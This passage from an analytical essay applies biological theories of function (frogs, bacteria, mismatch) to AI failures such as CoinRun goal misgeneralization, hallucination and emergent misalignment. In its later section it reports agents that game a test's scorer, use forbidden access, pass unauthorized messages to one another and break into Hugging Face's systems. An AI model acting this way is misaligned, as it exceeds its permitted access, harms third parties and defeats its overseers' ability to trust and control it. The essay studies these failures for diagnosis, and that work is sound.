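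Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. An observer cannot choose between two reward functions if the behaviour is the best possible under both in every situation observed. They also link this to *underspecification*, where a network can learn many patterns that fit its training data equally well. Which one it learns depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training method, meaning their built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

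### The frog and the bacterium

Philosophers of biology call their version of this problem the indeterminacy of function. Most of them came to it while trying to explain how a mental state can be about something. On one family of theories, what a state is about depends on the function of the mechanisms that produce or use it, so if the function is unclear, what the state is about is unclear too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys the debate. The question of function arises for the CoinRun agent whether or not it has mental states.

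The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The philosopher Jerry Fodor assumed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. But a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only if the mechanism is for detecting flies rather than small, dark, moving things.

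Fred Dretske used the example of marine bacteria that follow an internal magnet down to water low in oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. The bacteria seem to have been misled, but if the function of their magnets is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly. A second sense would not remove the difficulty. If the bacteria could also find deep water by its darkness, one could still say that their senses had the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

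Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer cues could take that thing's place. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. It would have implied, implausibly, that inborn senses can never be in error. It is still sensible advice about training. If an agent had met coins in many places, beside many different objects, the list of substitutes for the coin would be much longer, and "whatever is at the right-hand end" would not be on it.

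Karen Neander described a related difficulty that does not depend on things always occurring together. Suppose natural selection favours a changed form of haemoglobin in a population of antelopes. The change increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. The better pasture makes them healthier and better at escaping predators. Selection favours the change for all of these effects, since each leads to the next.

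CoinRun raises both Fodor's difficulty and Neander's. Varied training levels would resolve Fodor's, because they separate the coin from the end of the level. Neander's would remain, because an agent that found coins anywhere would still do so by reacting to a patch of colour, approaching it and touching it, and each step helped to earn the reward. Varied levels also produce a different agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, they learned what such training leads to, but this does not settle what the original agent's behaviour was for.

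### The main answers

One answer is to choose the most proximal effect. In her later work, Neander supported this for the senses by arguing that natural selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that ancestors actually had. A frog's visual system reacts to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, even though this helped the frog's ancestors because those things were food.

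Engineers could apply Neander's point in an experiment. They could take copies of the agent saved during training, hide the coin in otherwise ordinary training levels, and see whether the copies choose different moves. If they don't, sensitivity to the coin cannot be what training favoured. The evidence from finished agents is less direct. The agents that Langosco and colleagues tested responded somewhat to the coin, but they ran on through a permeable end wall, which supports running right as the proximal function. If that is correct, Fagerberg and Garson, who hold that a part's only function is its most proximal effect, would have to conclude that the agent is performing its function properly. They could add that this is a mismatch, because a beneficial effect of that function no longer occurs.

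Another answer, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed, is to ask what the user of a signal needs. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. According to *Teleosemantics*, the calls stand for leopards, eagles and snakes because those are the dangers that each response helps a monkey survive. Likewise, the frog's tongue and stomach need food, so the signal from its eyes stands for food. In CoinRun, running right earned a reward only because a coin lay there. On this answer, the behaviour was for getting the coin, and in the test levels the agent fails to get it.

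That failure need not be a malfunction. Millikan distinguishes failing to perform a function from malfunctioning, and says that many normal traits succeed only part of the time because they need the environment to cooperate. Fagerberg and Garson quote this distinction and reject it, but CoinRun counts as a mismatch if we accept it. Cofnas, whose classification of mismatches relies on Millikan's theory, would presumably call the case a misrepresentation if some state inside the agent stands for the coin's position.

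Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan with an invented species, the kimu, that closely resembles the CoinRun agent. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at red things, and so they happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state stands for the absence of snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would join them. It seems wrong to say that the kimu were looking for safety, and just as wrong to say that the CoinRun agent was looking for the coin. But Pietroski's objection concerns what the animals have in mind. Even if they want only to see red, the mutation still spread because it helped them escape the snorf.

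A third answer is to accept that a behaviour can have several functions. In 1995 Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths called the indeterminacy "genuine" but "harmless", because selection can be described truthfully in more or less abstract terms. A more recent defender, Bergman, compares the indeterminacy to the ordinary vagueness of words. On this view, all three verdicts on CoinRun may be acceptable for different purposes.

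Choosing which effect counts as the function can do more harm when somebody has an interest in the verdict. Griffiths and Matthewson want a biological test of disease partly so that they can say that Soviet psychiatrists made a biological error when they diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". Fagerberg and Garson object that a test cannot restrain anyone who is free to choose the function. A company whose coding assistant had corrupted a customer's accounts could likewise describe the assistant's function as passing tests, and then report that it was working.

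Some philosophers combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar held that the frog's signal stands for small, dark, moving *food*. The corresponding answer for CoinRun is that the behaviour was for getting a coin at the right-hand end. Test levels rarely have a coin there, so this would be closer to a fuel failure. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and proposes another.

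| Answer | The frog's response is for | The CoinRun agent's behaviour was for | Verdict on CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal effect | small, dark, moving things | running right | no malfunction; a mismatch if the lost coin counts as a distal effect |
| What the user of the signal needs | food | getting the coin | mismatch |
| Several functions | any of these | any of these | depends on the purpose of the description |
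| Combination | small, dark, moving food | getting a coin at the right-hand end | mismatch, closer to a fuel failure |

Neander and Millikan disagree about what the frog's signal stands for, but a diagnosis of mismatch can use both their answers. Neander's identifies the proximal function, and Millikan's identifies the benefit that used to follow from it. There is a mismatch when the function is still performed but the benefit no longer follows. Mismatch is therefore the best of the three verdicts on CoinRun. "The agent works" is true but incomplete, because running right earned reward in training only by leading to the coin.

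This conclusion depends on knowing the scoring rule. The log would be the same under $R$ and $R'$, but the program contains $R$, under which touching the coin produced the reward. Anyone can read the rule in CoinRun, but when people score a system's answers, nobody has written down how they would have scored an answer they never saw.

### Intention, signal and reinforcement

A trained system, unlike a mayfly, has designers. What its behaviour was for can mean three things: what the designers intended, what the training signal rewarded, or what training in fact reinforced. The coding assistant's developer intended it to write correct programs, and the training signal rewarded passing tests. Training reinforced some disposition inside the model that, on the exercises, produced correct programs that passed the tests.

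Distinguishing the intention, the training signal and the disposition that training reinforced also clarifies how types of AI failure differ. In reward misspecification, the signal departs from the intention. In goal misgeneralization, the signal may match the intention, but the disposition departs from both after a distribution shift.

Cofnas draws a similar distinction for animals. He follows Millikan in holding that the function of a behaviour learned through rewards is to get the reward. So the hand-shaking cat's trick performs its function, and only the learning mechanism behind it fails. This resembles reward misspecification, where the behaviour earns its reward but the training fails to produce what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the agent learned to collect the reward reliably, so the training succeeded by its own measure, but the learned behaviour later stopped earning the reward.

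Each source of function leads to a different judgment. If the designers' intention determines what the CoinRun agent is for, the agent fails whenever it misses a coin. Calling this a malfunction is natural, since people say a product has malfunctioned when it does not do what its makers promised. But engineers also distinguish a broken unit from a bad design. If a toaster model burns thick slices of bread even when built exactly as planned, replacing one toaster with another of the same model won't help. The agent is like these toasters because every copy of it would miss the same coins.

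The designers' intention is therefore a poor guide to whether something in the system has broken. It is a better guide to whether the result is harmful, although other people's interests matter too. In the proximal-function test, what training reinforced determines a behaviour's function, because it explains why the system behaves as it does.

Even in CoinRun, the signal that trained the agent's behaviour differed from the official reward. The part of the network that chooses actions, the *actor*, learns partly from the estimates of future reward made by another part, the *critic*. After training, the critic gave higher estimates to positions just before the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. If it also did so during training, the actor was learning partly from a signal that favoured the wall. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust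 proxy". They warn that the actor and critic could also disagree when the critic estimates reward correctly.

A trait's function can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that *recent* selection determines a trait's function. A language model might pick up a habit of apologizing in pretraining, because apologies are common in the text it learned to predict, and keep the habit because people later gave apologetic answers high scores. On this view, the habit would now be for pleasing those people, even though it didn't originate for that reason.

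### Is training enough like selection?

All of this assumes that training resembles natural selection closely enough for a trained behaviour to have selected effects. The assumption has some support from biology and philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau and Dretske both allow functions to come from learning, and Millikan allows them to come from the spread of ideas. Garson argues for a looser notion of selection, in which it is enough that some things, such as connections between nerve cells, persist and others do not, even if nothing copies itself.

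Training in which a system acts and receives rewards fits Garson's notion fairly well. The CoinRun agent tries various moves, partly at random, and those that lead to a coin become more frequent. Pretraining a language model fits less well, because the training procedure already has the correct next word and calculates directly how to make it more probable, so there are no rival attempts to select from. We can still ask why pretraining gave the model a particular disposition, but the answer is less like an account of selection.

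If the assumption is false, trained systems have no selected effects. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, an exact replica of Davidson forms by chance. On theories that base function on past selection, Swampman's heart was never selected for pumping, so it has no function and cannot malfunction. The CoinRun agent's behaviour would likewise have no function. Nobody could say that the agent was still doing what training selected it to do, and the proximal-function test would not apply.

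Some of the diagnosis would survive. The agent would still do worse when the coin has moved, since the inequality $f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r)$ does not involve function, and the designers' intention would still exist. But the claim that no part is broken would be lost, except in the sense an engineer uses when comparing a product with its plans, and nobody drew up plans for the network's parameters.

Theories of function that do not depend on history would avoid the problem but create another. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. If the training reward takes the place of fitness, the CoinRun agent's behaviour has the function of reaching the coin wherever it is, because that would earn the reward. An agent that misses the coin would then be failing at its function, just as a damaged one would. By the same reasoning,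 a mayfly's response to polarized light has the function of avoiding solar panels, which removes most of the difference between the mismatched mayfly and the blind one.

### Does a network have parts?

The proximal-function test was made for organs such as hearts and ovaries, which do different things. Fagerberg and Garson argue that functions exist only where a system has different parts that are meant to do different things. If "keeping the animal alive" were a function, the heart, liver and lungs would all share it, and it would not distinguish them. The same objection applies to the claim that everything in a neural network has the function of earning reward. A single score shaped all the network's parameters, so on that view they would all have failed whenever the reward fell. The test requires parts with distinct contributions, but a network's designers usually specify only its general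 layout.

One of the clearest attempts to find such parts is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined the inner workings of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 square in the top right corner. The network has about 3.5 million parameters, and nobody had assigned any of them to deal with cheese.

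Mini and colleagues first tested the mouse in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. They could predict its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, such as that from the fork to the cheese, making a little over a third fewer errors than if they had always predicted "cheese". Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the mouse more than its distance on foot would suggest. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

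They then looked about halfway through the network, where it represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers called *channels*. In 11 of them, the numbers were high wherever the cheese was. To check that these channels guide the mouse, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else.

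One experiment set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value. The mouse then often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, raising a measure of how directly the mouse headed for the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. No edit would send the mouse to certain places in the maze.

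These channels are the nearest thing to an organ yet described in a network known to misgeneralize its goal. They are redundant, but so are some organs, such as the kidneys. Their proximal function would be to indicate where the cheese is. They still do this when the cheese is far from the corner, so they are not broken, and the mouse's trips to the corner need another explanation.

One plausible explanation is that the network learned two tendencies, to head for the corner and to turn towards the cheese when it is near. Together they would nearly always have succeeded in training, because the cheese was always close to the corner, and they would also account for the effect of distance. If this is right, each tendency still does what it did in training, and the mouse goes wrong because cheese now appears in places where the two compete. The failure would then be a mismatch, with no part of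 the network malfunctioning. But Mini and colleagues did not isolate channels for the corner or find what decides between the two tendencies. If some part of the network has the job of choosing the route to the cheese, that part may be malfunctioning.

Finding the channels also does not remove the indeterminacy. They may indicate cheese, or only the patch of colour that depicts it on the screen. The two coincided in every maze, as Fodor's flies coincided with small, dark, moving things, and Neander's answer would favour the patch of colour. The experiments also do not show why training kept the channels, since Mini and colleagues studied only the finished network. A more direct test would use copies saved at intervals during training. Researchers could disable the channels in each copy and measure how much reward it loses in ordinary training mazes, to find out whether tracking the cheese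 increased reward while the channels were forming.

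## Testing the diagnosis on language models and agents

In the games, researchers could read the scoring rule, move the coin and watch the result. Commercial language models have much longer training histories, and outsiders see only parts of them. Doctors who suspect a disease comes from a mismatch also work with incomplete records, and their standards of proof carry over to AI fairly well.

### Three criteria from medicine

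Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) point out in *Applying an Evolutionary Mismatch Framework to Understand Disease Susceptibility* that for at least a century people have assumed that a wide range of illnesses are "diseases of civilization". They want researchers to test each illness instead. Researchers would need to show that the illness is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one, identify a particular difference between the two environments that causes it, and find the molecular or physiological process that leads from that difference to the illness.

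Heart disease is Lea and colleagues' fullest example. Researchers compare people in industrial countries with groups that live mainly by foraging or growing their own food, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia. Heart disease is very rare in these groups, and their blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. But the populations also differ in sanitation, medical care and age, any of which could affect the figures. Lea and colleagues therefore examine exercise as a possible cause. Hadza and Tsimane adults are active for more than 900 minutes a week, and people in industrial countries who exercise about that much also have low rates of heart disease. The proposed mechanism is that exercise increases the body's production of nitric oxide, makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation. However, people who exercise a great deal may have been healthier to begin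 with, so the evidence that exercise explains the difference in heart disease is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists.

A mechanism at the level of genes is much harder to find. Lea and colleagues look for variants that past selection favoured and that now do harm, and they know of only a handful of clear cases. Certain variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations and among African Americans. In the United States, they raise the risk of kidney disease. A variant of another gene, *CREBRF*, makes cells store more fat and use less energy. In Samoans it raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold, which fits James Neel's idea of a thrifty genotype. But it also lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes, the disease Neel wanted to explain, 1.6-fold.

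### The same criteria for AI

A diagnosis of mismatch in an AI system has to meet three criteria. First, the failure must be more common or worse after a distribution shift than in the part of training that formed the behaviour. Second, a specific difference between the two settings must cause the failure, and changing only that difference must change the failure rate. Third, the failure must come from a disposition that training rewarded and that still responds as it did then. CoinRun comes close to meeting all three, because only the coin's position changes and the agents still run right as skilfully as before.

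The criteria alone do not prevent empty claims. Every customer's situation differs from training in some way, so after any failure, someone can find a difference and blame it. When the coding assistant corrupts a customer's accounts, an investigator might notice that the program was fifteen years old, had comments in Portuguese and handled money, all of which were rare in the training exercises. If that were enough, every failure after a shift would be a mismatch, and the diagnosis would add nothing to "distribution shift". An investigator can guard against this by stating in advance which results would show that the failure is something else.

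| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The system fails as often on its training tasks, by the same measure | a fault in the training signal, or a lack of ability |
| Restoring the named condition does not restore performance | another cause, or damage |
| A version trained without the supposed disposition fails just as often | the disposition is not the mechanism |
| A little extra training does not produce competent behaviour in the new conditions | capability misgeneralization |

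We can infer less from a failure to recover if the system has kept training since the shift, because it may have learned something new, like the gosling that imprinted on a fox.

### Confident false answers

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which their developers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

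Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to both main stages of training. They prove that a pretrained model should be expected to produce errors even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing true statements with judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Use the model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of the mixture that this method gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the share of the model's own statements that are false. Then

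$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \dfrac{|T|}{|F|} - \delta$

where $|T|$ and $|F|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. The term $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|T|/|F|$ is under 1 percent for birthdays. If the judge gets 10 percent of the mixture wrong, close to 20 percent of the model's own birthday statements, or more, will be false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that isn't in its training text. Statisticians use the share of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate the share missing from it, and the same share limits how accurate the model can be. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the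 model to be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. So a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that never does.

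Kalai and colleagues' account of why language models bluff sounds like a mismatch. They describe the models as always in "test-taking" mode, and compare them with students who bluff in exams and learn the value of admitting uncertainty only outside school. Bluffing can raise an exam score, but it can harm a patient who asks about a drug.

The criteria point to a diagnosis other than mismatch. The argument doesn't imply that guesses are wrong more often for customers than in tests. The bound on errors in pretraining doesn't involve a distribution shift, since it concerns the statements a model produces when it imitates its training text. If the developers want honest answers but reward lucky guesses, the fault is reward misspecification.

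Comparing a model's behavior in tests and after release is informative only if it measures the quality of the answers in both settings. A confident guess was already a bad answer in the test. A defender of the mismatch diagnosis could reply that the guess does harm only after release, when people rely on it. But nobody relies on anything a model does in training either, so by this measure every fault would become a mismatch on release.

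Some false answers could still come from a mismatch. A model might learn to admit ignorance in ordinary conversation but guess when a question looks like part of an exam, so a patient who typed out a list of options would get a guess. An experimenter could check by asking the same questions in both forms and comparing the number of false answers. The birthday example suggests a more general habit, since the model guessed even though it was explicitly asked to answer only if sure.

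Other false answers seem to come from inability. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it. Giving more credit for admitting ignorance might teach a model to decline such questions, but not how to count the letters.

### Misconduct that spread from cheating

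A badly written checker in a coding task can reward a program that fools it, and a model trained on such tasks may learn to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The model may also learn to misbehave outside coding, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews the evidence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved, although the training examples contained only code. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

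Betley's models learned by copying examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied cheating learned from rewards. According to the same review, they combined real coding tasks from Anthropic's training with extra training on specially written documents, and found that misconduct spread strongly and consistently.

Rewarding a model for fooling a checker does not reward it for deceiving people about other things. If the misconduct did spread from the cheating, it is a byproduct with no selected effect of its own, and only a concept of mismatch as broad as the one Lloyd and colleagues defend could cover it.

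Even on that concept, the evidence for a mismatch is weak. The comparison needs a measure that applies both to the coding tasks and to everything else. If the measure is whether the model does what its developers want, the model was already doing badly on the coding tasks, because it was cheating. If the measure is malicious advice, the model does well on the coding tasks, but almost any model would, because nobody asks for advice there. The shift then looks important only because the harm had no opportunity to appear before it.

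*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone. The model learned ways to cheat that depended on the context, and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. But it did not become misaligned more broadly, and its new behaviour seldom extended beyond seeking success or reward where that was fairly easy. The specially written documents are an obvious possible explanation for the contrast with Anthropic's result, though the two studies may differ in other ways. Testing this would require training the same model on the same tasks with and without the documents.

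That experiment would be worth doing, but it would compare two ways of training, whereas a claim of mismatch compares one trained system in two environments. Researchers have so far learned something about which kinds of training make misconduct spread, but not whether any conditions after training bring it out.

Testing copies of the model saved during training would help more. Researchers could ask each copy about medicine, money and politics, and note when the misconduct first appears. If it appears on every subject as soon as the model starts to cheat, rewarding the cheating has probably produced one broad disposition, and reward misspecification explains the whole pattern. If the model goes wrong only on subjects far from its training, and training on a few examples from those subjects corrects it, the change of subject is part of the cause.

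### Agents that pursued a test's scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use weaknesses in software. It ran the test with *agents*, copies of a model that act on a computer over long periods. In each task, the agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

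METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which include the *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes to itself as it works. An AI system then sorted the reasons that 100 agents wrote down during the hour when most agents joined the attack. Of these 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the test's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, 89 expressed interest in solutions or the records of other attempts, and 21 wrote about helping other agents. Information about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100.

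Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents aimed to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Within hours, they had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without doing the task. But a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect the scorer to check that they had used the intended weakness, which OpenAI's version did not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the whole effort did not improve the score.

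OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident partly to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. According to the report, exchanging messages took the models out of the "typical distribution" in which they train. In the terms of this diagnosis, the agents had dispositions that training had rewarded, and they met conditions for which it had not prepared them.

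The best evidence for that comes from the 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which probably have no solution. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchange, which resembles the graded relation between exercise and health. A disposition to keep trying is useful when nearly every task has a solution, but it can lead an agent to forbidden methods when a task has none. This would be a signal failure, because being given a task would no longer mean that it can be done.

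Contact with other agents is a weaker candidate for the cause. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part in the attack. But agents mostly found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task, so they were a self-selected group, much as people who exercise a lot may already have been healthy.

Training had already rewarded the forbidden methods, which is a problem for a diagnosis of mismatch. OpenAI found in its records, for example, an agent that had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that did not allow it. The agent took control of parts of the computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and was also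 rewarded. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model in the incident, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems in one of those runs.

The unauthorized messages between agents have a similar history. Some of OpenAI's training gave agents an official tool for working together, and cooperating helped them succeed there. OpenAI believes that agents generalized from this and began to leave each other notes where they had no such tool. That step alone looks like a useful habit in the wrong place. But training then reinforced the habit, and in one run the more serious unauthorized messages, such as those that passed data between agents, rose sharply while the overall rate stayed about the same.

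The agents were therefore doing badly in training, and getting worse, if the measure is whether they keep to the methods that OpenAI allows. This is reward misspecification, but there may be a mismatch as well, since the impossible tasks and long reasoning may explain why a habit of small cheats grew into an attack on another company.

The agents' mistake about the scorer is a mismatch of a sort, though a minor one. A published description of a test is usually a good guide to how it will be scored, but this one was not. The damage to Hugging Face would have been the same if the paper had been right about the scorer, so the mismatch explains why the agents' effort was useless much better than it explains why it was harmful.

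OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems during this test can fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and software used in its commercial products. The setting therefore matters, but these experiments compare the test with commercial use, and a claim of mismatch needs a comparison with training. Good instructions could equally be suppressing a habit that training should never have rewarded.

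The agents' own reasoning also fits signal failure poorly. A mayfly on a solar panel has no indication that anything is wrong, but in the samples METR checked, agents often wrote that what they or other agents were doing was outside the task, and they rarely stopped for that reason. One agent continued after writing that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Agents mentioned alerting a human in very few transcripts, and none tried to.

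Both accounts have limits. METR agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the incident as a rare accident. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts, and had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

OpenAI could separate the explanations by giving the same model solvable tasks, impossible tasks, and impossible tasks with an accepted way to report that they are impossible. If persistence is the mismatched trait, the model should use forbidden methods mostly on impossible tasks, and rarely when it can report that a task is impossible. If it has learned to cheat whenever cheating helps, it should also cheat on solvable tasks when that is quicker.

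### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

The CoinRun agent runs to the right in level after level. One might expect a working part that responds to the wrong thing to fail consistently, and a broken part to fail erratically. If this were reliable, an investigator could tell mismatch from malfunction just by running the system many times.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a way to measure the difference. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

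$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, the researchers score each automated test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then compare each attempt's scores with a perfect row of 1s. Suppose a task has ten tests and two models each fail three per attempt. The first always fails the same three. Its average squared error is 0.3, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second fails three at random each time. Its average result on every test is 0.7, which gives a squared bias of 0.3² = 0.09 and a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total error is again 0.3, but variance makes up 70% of it, so the incoherence is 0.7. Running the second model several times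 and combining the answers could remove most of its errors, but doing the same with the first would not help.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on questions covering science, general knowledge, software repair and the models' attitudes to AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on the questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

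In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

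If so, goal misgeneralization will account for only a modest share of failures. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer, because bias is undefined without one, and they believe reward misspecification played no significant part in these tasks. Where the training signal is poor, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. The incident at OpenAI may be an example, because hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn about the same scorer, even though they often got in each other's way.

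Variable answers can come from a consistent disposition that is working as trained, so high incoherence does not necessarily indicate a malfunction. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is working properly will vary its answers when it assigns a substantial probability to several of them. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays differ, and a measurement of incoherence would attribute much of that error to variance. Yet the model consistently answers with a date, whether or not it has learned the correct one, and if Kalai and colleagues are right, the scoring of tests encourages this habit.

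A mismatch can also increase variation. Lea and colleagues count *decanalization* as a form of mismatch. In decanalization, a trait that selection had kept close to one best value spreads out after a rapid change of environment, because genes that used to make no difference start to matter. The parallel is loose, since decanalization is variation among the members of a population and incoherence is variation across repeated attempts by one system. The example still shows that erratic results don't exclude a mismatch. Consistent results don't exclude a malfunction either, since a damaged heart may always beat too slowly.

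The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* were not designed to settle this. Hägele and colleagues compared questions, answer lengths and model sizes, but did not compare training conditions with later ones or investigate the mechanism behind the variance. Their test of repeated attempts is still evidence against the idea that something is broken. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. A system whose errors shrink when its attempts are averaged probably has much of the ability it needs but uses it unreliably.

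The measure could still help with diagnosis if researchers applied it to the same system before and after a shift. A signal failure should raise bias while changing variance little. Researchers could test what a malfunction does by deliberately damaging a model, for instance by corrupting some of its parameters, and seeing which part of the error grows.

### The four diagnoses

None of the four cases meets all three criteria. For the agents at OpenAI, a mismatch is a plausible part of the explanation.

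| Case | Behaviour rewarded in training | Change of environment | Evidence | Most defensible diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false answers | guessing when unsure | from tests, where wrong answers cost nothing, to people who rely on the answers | a proof about pretraining and an argument about test scores, both from Kalai and colleagues; no sign that guesses are wrong more often after release | reward misspecification, added to errors that pretraining would produce anyway |
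| Misconduct that spread from cheating | cheating on coding tasks | from coding tasks to other subjects | strong spread in the study at Anthropic; little in one that used reinforcement learning alone | reward misspecification with a possible byproduct; a mismatch only on the broad concept, and unproven |
| Agents that pursued a scorer | forbidden methods, persistence and cooperation | impossible tasks, very long reasoning, messages from other agents | transcripts that METR examined; training records that only OpenAI has examined | reward misspecification; a mismatch may explain the scale |
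| Errors that change between attempts | correct answers | none measured | at least 30 answers to most questions, from Hägele and colleagues; no test of the mechanism | unreliable ability on hard tasks; neither malfunction nor mismatch shown |

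## Choosing a remedy and reporting the failure

An engineer who blames the training signal will rewrite the scoring. That won't help a system with corrupted parameters, and it will do little for one that fails only with an unfamiliar kind of customer. Each diagnosis leads to a different remedy, and each remedy depends on a condition that may not hold.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Condition | Main cost | Likely way to fail |
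|---|---|---|---|---|
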